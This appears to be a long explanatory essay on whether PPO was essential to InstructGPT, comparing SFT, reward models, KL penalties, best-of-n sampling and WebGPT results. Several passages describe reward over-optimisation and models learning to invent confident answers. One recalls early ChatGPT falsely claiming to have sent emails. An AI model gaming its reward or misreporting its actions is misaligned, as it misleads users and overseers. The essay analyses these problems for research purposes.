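# Was PPO essential to the InstructGPT recipe?

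## The InstructGPT recipe and what its authors measured

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI announced in January 2022, and the name also refers to the method that produced them. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing one token after another. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had been pretrained, meaning it had learned to predict the next token in a large body of internet text. GPT-3 wrote fluently, but it often treated an instruction as text to continue. Given a zucchini recipe and a request to turn it into a shopping list, it supplied the next step of the recipe, with oven temperature and baking time. InstructGPT also began with the oven, but it wrote the list.

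OpenAI's method has three stages. First, contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the language model learns to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors rank several model-written answers to the same prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to score answers. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Learning from scored attempts is called reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023 several groups reported equal or better results without PPO, which raised the question of what had produced the 2022 results.

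The main evidence from 2022 is OpenAI's own paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with the help of about 40 contractors. Their measurements apply to these models, but OpenAI used a slightly different method to train the InstructGPT models it sold, according to a footnote in its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

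### Demonstrations and rankings

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a pretrained model to imitate example responses. The training set had 12,725 prompts, each with a demonstration written by a contractor. Contractors also wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and the other 1,430 came from customers who had tried an earlier model on OpenAI's website. As in pretraining, each learning step raises the probability of each token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. OpenAI trained on the full set 16 times. After one pass, the model was getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is usually a reason to stop, but further passes kept raising human ratings of its answers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose their final SFT models by the reward model's score.

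To train that reward model, they needed preference data, which records which response to a prompt a judge preferred. For each of 33,207 prompts, 26,584 of them from customers, a contractor ranked 4 to 9 responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Most of the responses came from SFT models, and some came from earlier models already trained with PPO.

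The reward model is itself a language model, with 6 billion parameters, whose output layer OpenAI replaced with one that produces a single number. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_w$ be the response the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The gap between their scores is $\Delta=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$. For each prompt, training minimises the loss

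$$-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

which is the average of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ over the prompt's pairs. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Two responses with equal scores get a predicted preference of 50%. If one scores a full point higher, the model predicts that a contractor will prefer it 73% of the time. The loss is large when the model gave the rejected response the higher score, and training pulls the two scores the right way. Only differences matter to this loss, so OpenAI was free to shift the scale, and set it so that the human demonstrations scored zero on average.

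The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which limits how accurate any reward model can be at predicting their choices. In a cross-validation experiment, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. By this rough comparison, a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

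### From the policy gradient to PPO

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the policy, which here is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The PPO stage used 31,144 prompts, all from customers, and no human labels. In each episode, the policy generates a response to one prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. OpenAI ran about 256,000 episodes, or roughly eight per prompt.

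The basic tool for learning from scores is the policy gradient. Let $s_t$ be the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and $a_t$ the token that comes next. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, give the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the policy's parameters:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

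This is an average over the $N$ tokens of a batch. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that makes the token more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better than expected the outcome was after the policy chose that token. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The expected reward comes from a value function, another network that takes an unfinished response and predicts the reward still to come. If it predicts 0.6 and the response ends up earning 1.1, the advantage is about 0.5, and the update favours the tokens that led there. Had it predicted 1.5, the advantage would have been negative, and the update would have made those tokens less likely. InstructGPT's value function had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model.

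Sampling responses is expensive, so it is tempting to take several update steps on one batch. Schulman and colleagues warn that with the plain policy gradient this often produces destructively large updates, since the samples describe a policy that no longer exists after the first step. PPO keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved since sampling, through the ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

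where $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that the policy now gives the token and $p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})$ the probability it gave when it wrote the response. PPO then maximises a clipped objective, in which $\hat{E}_t$ is again the average over the batch:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right]$$

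OpenAI set $\epsilon$ to 0.2 for InstructGPT. The objective stops increasing once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling time, or a token with a negative advantage has become 20% less likely. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum leaves the correction unclipped. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move in one update, that avoids the heavier calculations the earlier method TRPO needs to enforce one.

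The original evidence for PPO's clip came from simulated robot tasks. Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the objective on seven of them and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. The average score was −0.39 without a clip or any other restraint, 0.82 with the clip at $\epsilon=0.2$, and 0.74 with the best version of a penalty on policy change. Some restraint was therefore necessary on these tasks, but the clip did only modestly better than the best penalty. The networks had two layers of 64 units, and the algorithm made several passes over each batch.

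For InstructGPT, OpenAI split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and went through them once. On the first minibatch, the policy is still the one that wrote the responses, so every probability ratio equals 1 and PPO's clip has no effect. The clip can affect only the other seven updates, after the policy has begun to change. How much it contributed is unknown, because Ouyang and colleagues report no run without it.

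### The KL penalty and the pretraining mix

PPO did not maximise the reward model's raw score. The reward model is an imperfect predictor, and a policy that pursues its score hard enough will find responses that score well and are no better, or are worse. This is over-optimisation. As a guard against it, Ouyang and colleagues charged the policy for moving away from the SFT model it started from. Their full objective is

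$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{\text{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting point. The average of $\log(\pi^{\text{RL}}/\pi^{\text{SFT}})$ over the trained policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from that starting point.

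In an invented example with $\beta=0.02$, OpenAI's setting, a 100-token response has a reward model score of 1.5, and the trained policy makes each token about 22% more likely than the SFT model did. Over 100 tokens that gives a log ratio of 20, so the penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and the penalised reward is 1.1. A second response scores 1.7 but has a log ratio of 50, so its penalty is 1.0 and its penalised reward is 0.7. The policy therefore earns more from the first response, even though the reward model scored it lower.

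Human ratings were poor when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and best when it was between about 0.01 and 0.02. The penalty and PPO's clip both restrain the policy, but the clip limits how far it moves within one batch, while the penalty limits its total distance from the SFT model over the whole run. The penalty is also part of the objective and could be used with another algorithm, so evidence that InstructGPT needed the penalty doesn't show that it needed PPO.

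The last term of the objective, with coefficient $\gamma$, trains the model on ordinary pretraining data and doesn't use human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made the model worse at standard language tasks, a decline they call an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed pretraining updates into the PPO stage, with eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated. They call models with $\gamma=0$ "PPO" and models with $\gamma=27.8$ "PPO-ptx", and they use "InstructGPT" to mean PPO-ptx unless they specify otherwise.

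On SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, the 175-billion-parameter models scored 69.8 (GPT-3), 65.9 (SFT), 52.0 (PPO) and 69.9 (PPO-ptx) when given a few worked examples in the prompt. On French-to-English translation, the scores were 39.9, 35.1, 26.6 and 36.8, so PPO-ptx recovered most of the loss but not all of it. Strengthening the KL penalty instead failed to undo the losses on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with a coefficient one hundred times the default. The "PPO stage" of InstructGPT thus included a good deal of next-token prediction, and the model's performance on these tests depended on it.

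### What the contractors preferred

For the main evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Contractors compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models tested. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the contractors preferred its response to the baseline's.

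Contractors liked GPT-3's outputs least. They clearly preferred GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prompt, a prefix that gets it to follow instructions. They preferred SFT to that, and PPO to SFT. Adding the pretraining mix to PPO (PPO-ptx) made no large difference to their preferences. The order was the same for contractors who had produced none of the training data. Contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

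At the largest size, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), to few-shot GPT-3 in 71% (±4), and to the SFT baseline in 73.4% (±2). SFT ranked above few-shot GPT-3, so it is a little odd that InstructGPT did no better against few-shot GPT-3 than against SFT. The margins of error overlap, and win rates against different opponents do not add up, but the oddity is still a reason not to read too much into the exact size of each improvement.

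Truthfulness also improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues describe the PPO models' improvement over GPT-3 under human grading as small but significant. Automatic grading with one standard prompt showed a much larger gain, nearly all of it from the PPO stage. GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time, the SFT model 27%, and the PPO model 75%. The paper's acknowledgements thank two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic metrics overstated the PPO models' gains.

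The whole recipe took far less computing than pretraining. GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 and the PPO-ptx model 60. OpenAI concluded in its announcement that training this light could teach the model little that was new, and suggested that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The PPO-ptx run still took about twelve times as much computing as SFT, and this ratio matters most to a developer with a small budget. Whether PPO was worth the extra computing depends on what the comparison with SFT measured.

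### Why the comparison does not isolate PPO

The 73.4% win rate over the SFT baseline seems to be the most direct evidence about PPO, but it does not isolate PPO's effect, because the two models differed in many other ways.

| | SFT baseline (175B) | InstructGPT (175B PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 prompts, 16 passes | The same set, 2 passes |
| Human rankings | Only for choosing among finished models | 33,207 prompts, through the reward model |
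| Extra prompts without labels | None | 31,144 |
| Its own responses to learn from | None | About 256,000 |
| Pretraining text during fine-tuning | None | 10% mix in SFT, then eight examples per response |
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | 4.9 | 60 |

The most important difference is the rankings. Through the reward model, InstructGPT learned from hundreds of thousands of human judgements that the SFT baseline never trained on. The comparison is therefore between demonstrations alone and demonstrations plus preferences plus PPO. One would expect InstructGPT to win whether PPO was a uniquely good way to use preferences or any sensible method would have been enough.

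The prompts also differed in a way that favoured InstructGPT. The evaluation used customers' prompts, but contractors had written 89% of the prompts in the SFT set. Customers had written 80% of the prompts behind the reward model and all of those in the PPO stage, so InstructGPT had seen far more of the kind of request on which the contractors then judged it. Another result in the paper suggests how much that can matter. Ouyang and colleagues also used supervised learning to fine-tune the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. These models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons against the SFT baseline. Changing the training data thus moved the win rate more than 20 points from an even split, about as far as the whole step from SFT to InstructGPT. The parallel is loose, because public datasets heavy on classification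 and question answering are a more drastic change than contractors' prompts in place of customers' prompts, but it shows that a gap of this size can arise without reinforcement learning.

InstructGPT's PPO stage started from a different model than the SFT baseline. That model was trained for two passes over the demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in, because this gave better results after PPO. Ouyang and colleagues also tried to make the baseline strong. They tuned its learning rate and number of passes, and picked the version that the reward model scored highest. Because the reward model was trained on preference data, this selection let a little of that data influence a baseline meant to represent demonstrations alone. They chose the few-shot prompt for GPT-3 the same way, from candidates that two of them had each spent an hour writing.

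Isolating the effect of PPO would require keeping the rankings, the reward model and the prompts the same and changing only how the policy learns from them. The appendices contain many additional runs with different KL coefficients, learning rates, batch sizes, starting models and amounts of pretraining text, but all of them use PPO. There is no best-of-*n* run, in which the SFT model writes several responses and returns the one with the highest reward model score, and no run that fine-tunes the model to imitate only the best-ranked responses.

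In their list of open questions, the InstructGPT authors write that many other algorithms could train a policy on the same demonstrations and comparisons, perhaps with better results. They name two, neither of which the paper tests. Expert iteration alternates between finding better outputs than the policy would normally produce, by search or selection, and training the policy to imitate them. The simpler option is behaviour cloning, or plain imitation, on a subset of the comparison data. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short, admiring note written soon after the paper was published, also suggests trying to separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the human preference data.

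### Four meanings of "essential"

Much of the later disagreement arises because "PPO was essential to InstructGPT" can mean at least four things, which need different experiments to test.

- **The algorithm.** Something specific to PPO, such as the clip or the learned value function, did work that other reinforcement learning algorithms could not have done. The test is to keep the reward model and the prompts and swap in a simpler algorithm, for instance the plain policy gradient.
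- **Online reinforcement learning.** The policy had to write fresh responses during training and adjust to their scores, by PPO or by some other algorithm. A fair rival would use the same preference data but learn from a fixed set of responses collected beforehand, or by imitating selected ones.
- **The reward model.** A separate model had to turn the rankings into scores for responses that no human had judged. Best-of-*n* relies on this without any reinforcement learning. The claim fails if a policy trained directly on the ranked pairs does as well.
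- **The preference data.** Human judgements of which response is better contributed something that demonstrations could not. To test this one needs a model trained on more or better demonstrations, or one whose preference data come from a machine.

The claims differ in strength. If PPO was essential, so was online reinforcement learning, since PPO is one way of doing it, but the reverse does not follow. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every new response. The 2022 recipe got that score from a reward model for open-ended requests like those of OpenAI's customers, though a simple check of the answer would be enough for arithmetic. Human rankings may be valuable even without a reward model trained on them. A team that matches InstructGPT with a different reinforcement learning algorithm therefore has evidence against only the claim about PPO. A team that matches it by training on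 the same human rankings, without reinforcement learning or a reward model, can refute the claims that PPO, online reinforcement learning and the reward model were essential, but not the claim that the preference data was important.

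## The view that reinforcement learning was needed

Ouyang and colleagues never compared PPO with another way of using their rankings, so people who thought reinforcement learning was necessary had to argue from how learning works. In an April talk at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, John Schulman (2023) argued that imitation alone cannot stop a language model from making things up and that reinforcement learning can help. Schulman is a co-founder of OpenAI, lead author of the PPO paper and co-author of the InstructGPT paper. The same month, Yoav Goldberg (2023), a researcher in natural language processing, published an essay that restates Schulman's argument at greater length and adds two others.

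Goldberg at first didn't see why anyone should use reinforcement learning if the model could simply copy good answers. Each response earns only a single score, which doesn't show which parts were good, and somebody has to do the scoring. He eventually argued for reinforcement learning, but he defines it broadly. He counts "any method that uses an external scoring function" and leaves the choice among algorithms to others. By that definition, a team that samples several answers, scores them and trains the model to imitate the best one is doing reinforcement learning. His essay therefore doesn't argue for PPO in particular, and he didn't intend it to.

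### One demonstration, many possible answers

The news site The Decoder reported that one of Schulman's examples in the talk was the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?", with the demonstration "Sci-Fi". Supervised fine-tuning makes that answer more likely, and because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, the others must become less likely overall. "Science fiction" is just as good an answer and "Western" is wrong, but the training loss does not distinguish between them because neither is the demonstration.

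Goldberg's first argument is that imitation penalises a model for valid answers worded differently from the example, and may push it towards a phrasing that is hard for it to produce when it could already say the same thing another way. He reports that this never convinced him, because supervised learning works very well in practice. Results from InstructGPT's SFT models hint that the problem is real, since extra training improved their human ratings but worsened their word-for-word prediction. But that training was also imitation, so imitation still helped. At most, the argument shows that judging the whole response is a better guide than matching it word for word. Human rankings provide that judgement, whatever algorithm then learns from them.

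The second argument is that demonstrations are all positive examples, so nothing in them marks an answer as wrong. Goldberg draws on learning theory, where a careless or hostile teacher can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples. Suppose every question in the demonstrations rests on a true premise. A model could learn either to answer only when the premise is true or to go along with any premise, because the demonstrations fit both rules. If the model writes an answer that accepts a false premise and a teacher rejects it, the rejection shows that the second rule is wrong. Even a hostile teacher can't hide the error if it gives truthful verdicts when the learner asks.

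Goldberg calls that proviso reasonable for a theory, but InstructGPT did not meet it, because the teacher during the PPO stage was an imperfect reward model. Schulman said on the TalkRL podcast in 2022 that training against such a model eventually leads to over-optimisation. In a later talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) explained that RLHF relies on one approximation after another, and that at every step the outcome can drift further from what the developers wanted.

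Negative feedback doesn't require reinforcement learning either. Every ranked pair includes a rejected response, so a method that trains on a fixed set of pairs also learns what to avoid. The theoretical argument does support letting the learner choose what to ask, which here means grading responses the model itself wrote. Goldberg offered no experiment with language models to show how much this helps.

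### The Han Solo question

Goldberg's main argument, which he took from Schulman, applies only to requests for facts that the model must supply from its own training. For these requests, he argues, imitation "teaches the model to lie". The argument does not cover requests that supply a text to work from, such as an article to summarise, or that ask for invention, such as a story.

Schulman's example was "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" A contractor who knows the film writes the correct answer, *Solo*, as the demonstration. Two models train on it, one whose pretraining text covered the film and one whose text did not. The first learns to answer a question by retrieving something it has stored. The second has nothing to retrieve. It may memorise this one answer, which is harmless but of little use. If it generalises, it learns to produce a plausible film title whenever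 somebody asks for one. This can happen even though the demonstration is true, because the contractor cannot see which facts each model has stored.

Replacing the demonstration with "I don't know" would reverse the problem, because the second model would learn to admit ignorance while the first learned to withhold a fact it had. A fixed answer cannot suit both models, but a fixed scoring rule can. Goldberg suggests very high scores for correct answers, medium-low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors. In an invented version, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. If a model's answer is correct with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is

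$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

so answering pays only when $p$ is above 0.75. If the first model gets the title right 95% of the time, it can expect 0.8 from answering and should answer. If the second guesses right 10% of the time, it can expect −2.6 and should abstain. Had errors cost nothing, guessing would never have done worse than abstaining, and the second model would have had no reason to stop.

This can carry over to new questions only if something inside the model tracks how likely it is to be right. That premise had experimental support when Schulman relied on it. He told Chauhan that language models' next-token predictions are generally well calibrated, meaning that tokens given an 80% probability turn out correct about 80% of the time, and he pointed to recent papers on whether models know what they know. He said it was a separate question whether the calibration extends to longer answers,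 though he thought the necessary information was in the model.

Goldberg would still use supervised fine-tuning first to teach the model to write "I don't know", because a model that never writes the phrase can never receive a score for it. According to The Decoder, Schulman likewise said that imitation can teach a model to express uncertainty or challenge a premise, and that reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. Goldberg adds that either method may produce a model that says "I don't know" too often, which he calls an open research question.

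Schulman and Goldberg also applied the argument to small open models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which many developers were building in early 2023 using a recipe made popular by Stanford's Alpaca. Schulman expected such models to learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. Goldberg expected that they would also sometimes refuse questions they could answer, because they would be copying refusals based on what another model didn't know. Goldberg says his core argument "provably holds", but he gives neither a formal proof nor an experiment, and The Decoder reports no experiment from the talk.

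InstructGPT's own results are weak evidence for this view. Ouyang and colleagues report that it made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but they measured this only on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Goldberg thinks supervised learning handles such tasks well. The comparison is also with GPT-3 rather than the SFT model. *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works* (2023), an explainer, cites the same paper for the claim that RLHF made hallucination worse. Both could be true if SFT had already brought the rate below 21%. The gain on TruthfulQA during the PPO stage looks more favourable to the view, but it was large only under automatic grading, and the test's questions are built around common misconceptions rather than what a particular model does and doesn't know.

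### Which training methods would fix it

The Han Solo argument doesn't depend on PPO's clip or value function. Any method that makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, including the plain policy gradient, would push the two models in the right directions.

Imitating the best of several samples is a less certain remedy, although Goldberg's definition includes it. Suppose the second model guesses eight times, each guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer. The chance that at least one guess is right is $1-0.9^8$, or about 57%, so in more than half of such cases the developer would fine-tune the model on a lucky guess and discard the wrong ones. The model would again be learning to assert an answer it had only guessed. A method that also learns from the bad samples avoids this, because the penalties for wrong guesses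 outweigh the reward for an occasional right one. The argument therefore supports training on the model's own graded answers, both good and bad. PPO does that, but a method that trains on pairs of the model's own answers, one better and one worse, could do it too.

All these methods need a grader that can identify wrong answers. In the hypothetical scoring rule, the grader has the film's correct title. InstructGPT's reward model had only what it had learned from pretraining and contractors' rankings. Suppose contractors can't check a confident made-up answer, and prefer an honest "I don't know" to it only 40% of the time. A reward model that matches those choices under the loss OpenAI used would score the made-up answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, so reinforcement learning would teach the language model to make up answers.

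Schulman acknowledged this problem in the Berkeley talk. According to The Decoder, he said that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers people prefer but does not effectively indicate how much better or more correct that answer is. He added that contractors sometimes lack the information to verify a claim, and that in practice the method rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers are even harder to grade because they usually mix correct and incorrect statements.

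Goldberg proposed a grader that needs no human rankings. A developer would keep the human-written answers but not train the model to copy them. The model would write its own answer, and a second model, trained by supervised learning to tell whether two texts mean the same thing, would compare it with the human one. "Solo" would match the reference and an invented title would not. If this works, it avoids the fault in imitation without human preference data or a reward model trained on it. So the best argument for reinforcement learning in the recipe gives little support to the claim that the preference data were essential.

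### Judging is easier than writing

The case for preference data is that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written. A model that imitates demonstrations perfectly will write about as well as its demonstrators, but rankings don't impose that limit. In his university lecture slides, *Large Language Models and RL from Human Feedback*, Daniel Brown introduces preferences with the question "What if I can't demonstrate something?" Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course based on his book about RLHF, asks whether it is easier to write a good demonstration or to choose between a good and a bad example. He shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish that two commercial models wrote in February 2025. Most people could pick the poem they preferred, though far fewer could write either one.

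Paul Christiano, another of InstructGPT's authors, had held a version of this view since 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he wrote that in the simplest plausible strategies for alignment, humans evaluate a model's actions and the model is then trained to produce highly rated ones. A commenter on the post argued, more practically, that good supervised data would have been much more laborious to produce and harder to control in fine detail, for instance in keeping a chatbot away from controversial statements. Later in 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team argued for preferences over demonstrations, based on its experience with annotators.

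Rankings could help a model write better responses than the contractors who trained it. Suppose one in five of the model's responses is better than what a contractor would have written. The chance that at least one of eight samples is better is then $1-0.8^8$, or about 83%. If the contractor can pick it out, the model has a better target than the contractor's own demonstration. Real contractors are less reliable, and InstructGPT's often disagreed with one another. Ouyang and colleagues' main evaluation also compared models with one another, not with the contractors' own answers, so its win rates cannot show whether InstructGPT had become better than its demonstrators.

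That calculation does not involve reinforcement learning, since the contractor, or a reward model in the contractor's place, only has to choose a response. The argument supports using preference data but does not show how a policy should learn from it. However, a 2025 theory of why online training helps is based on the same gap between judging and writing.

Judging is not always easy, either. Schulman described to Chauhan an OpenAI project called WebGPT, in which a model searched the web and wrote long answers. The raters often knew nothing about the topics, and he thought they would have struggled to judge the answers without cited sources. One comparison might take half an hour and yield a single usable bit of information about which answer was better. Raters also tended to prefer longer answers unless their instructions warned against it. This puts the two best arguments somewhat at odds,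 because a rater can judge tone or a poem quickly, but the Han Solo argument concerns factual questions, on which a rater may know no more than the model.

### How the claim changed

Practitioners have continued to make the general claim. In *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Cameron Wolfe calls RLHF a key component of training a state-of-the-art model and notes that most open-source research has emphasised supervised methods. Lambert makes a more modest claim in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*. He suggests, as an intuition, that SFT often teaches a model to repeat specific sequences of tokens, while preference tuning uses a contrast between responses to change answers as a whole. He adds that SFT is still necessary as a foundation. Methods without reinforcement learning can also use the contrast between a preferred and a rejected response, so this claim does not single out the third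 stage of OpenAI's recipe.

Schulman never took a position strong enough to support the view that PPO was essential. In 2022 he told Chauhan that reinforcement learning was "kind of the only framework" for optimising a model's behaviour towards a specific objective. In the same conversation he said that the quality of preference data often matters more than algorithmic details, and that best-of-*n* sampling can replace reinforcement learning.

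Schulman conceded more in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Patel asked whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because the model may not be able to reproduce even excellent human writing well. But he thought several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, with people editing the model's own outputs each time, could have come "pretty close". He described this as looking "a bit more like RL". It would need no PPO, reward model or rankings, but it would still correct what the model itself writes, which is the feature the theoretical arguments support. This was an expert's guess about an experiment that OpenAI had not reported.

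Schulman also recalled that early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails or called taxis, and that roughly 30 examples of the model explaining what it could not do were enough to fix this across many abilities. This is compatible with the claim that imitation cannot teach a model the limits of its knowledge, because the people writing the examples know that the model cannot send email but do not know whether it has stored the title of the Han Solo film. A bigger problem for the Han Solo argument is that OpenAI had released another instruction-following model shortly before ChatGPT, also trained with reinforcement learning, which he remembered as good at poetry but weaker on factuality and on recognizing its limitations.

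## The view that the reward model did the work: choosing the best of n samples

In 2022, Schulman told Chauhan that best-of-*n* sampling can replace reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already published an experiment in which best-of-*n* sampling outperformed reinforcement learning. That experiment supports the view that InstructGPT's improvement came from the reward model, which was trained on the contractors' rankings, and that PPO was just one way of getting high-scoring answers out of the language model.

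In best-of-*n* sampling, the SFT model generates *n* responses to the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. The reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring response. The method doesn't update any weights, so a developer who has finished the first two stages of the InstructGPT recipe can use it immediately.

Best-of-n sampling is the cleanest test of PPO because both methods start from the same SFT model and optimize for the same reward model's score. If best-of-n does as well as PPO, that is evidence against the claims about PPO and online reinforcement learning, but not against the claims about the reward model and the preference data.

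The test still has one flaw, because a best-of-*n* answer takes *n* times as much computing to produce. If selection wins, the extra computing may be part of the reason.

### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-*n* leaves the weights alone but changes which responses users see, so it has a KL divergence from the SFT model just as a PPO policy does. To calculate it, let $u$ be the share of the SFT model's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* samples falls below $u$ only if all *n* do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is then

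$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used this formula in an appendix. In that project, researchers used a reward model and PPO to train a model to summarise Reddit posts.

The formula is exact only in the idealised case where the model never writes the same response twice and no two responses tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and earns a reward for 1. Selection can at most make the output always 1, which is a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* is. The formula gives 3.17 nats at *n* = 64 and keeps growing with *n*.

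They also showed that if no single response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. If $\delta$ is one in a million and $n$ is 64, the error is below 0.01 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for paragraph-length answers but not for one-word answers.

Suppose the reward model's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution. The table shows what selection achieves.

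| Samples (*n*) | Average score of the chosen response (standard deviations above the mean) | KL divergence (nats) | Highest average score any policy could reach at that KL | How often the reward model prefers it to a single sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 94% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 99.9% |

The fourth column comes from a standard bound. If scores are normally distributed, a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ nats from the starting model can raise the average score by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Best-of-*n* achieves more than 90% of that maximum in every row, so PPO could beat it only slightly at the same KL divergence, at least on the reward model's score. The last column is $n/(n+1)$, because one additional sample has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being the best of all $n+1$.

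PPO can, however, move much further from the SFT model than selection can. Moving 20 nats by selection would take about 1.3 billion samples per answer. If the SFT model almost never writes the best responses, selection will not find them, but PPO might reach them through a series of small changes.

### What WebGPT found

OpenAI had already published the experiment in *WebGPT*. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with references to support its answers. They collected about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They used behaviour cloning on the demonstrations and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They then tried PPO with a KL penalty, best-of-*n* with 4, 16 or 64 samples, and the two together.

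In comparisons of 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred best-of-64 answers to the behaviour-cloned model's answers 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers 58% of the time. Adding PPO to best-of-64 brought little benefit, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its best model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on over-optimisation, reports that even best-of-4 made people significantly more likely to prefer the answers.

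Nakano and colleagues offer four possible reasons why selection did better than PPO. Best-of-64 used far more computing per answer. It could also visit many more websites and evaluate with hindsight which visits had been useful. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from behaviour-cloned and best-of-*n* models, which may have made it harder for selection to exploit than for PPO. Finally, PPO needs careful tuning, while selection does not.

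InstructGPT had no browser, so selection could not have benefited from the chance to browse again, and WebGPT probably overstates how well it would have done there. The training data for WebGPT's reward model may also have favoured selection, whereas InstructGPT's reward model saw some responses from models already trained with PPO. WebGPT's tuning results are still relevant to InstructGPT, because they show that a weak baseline can make reinforcement learning look much more valuable than it is. Tuning the behaviour-cloned baseline's number of training passes and sampling randomness closed much of the gap the team had first seen between it and PPO.

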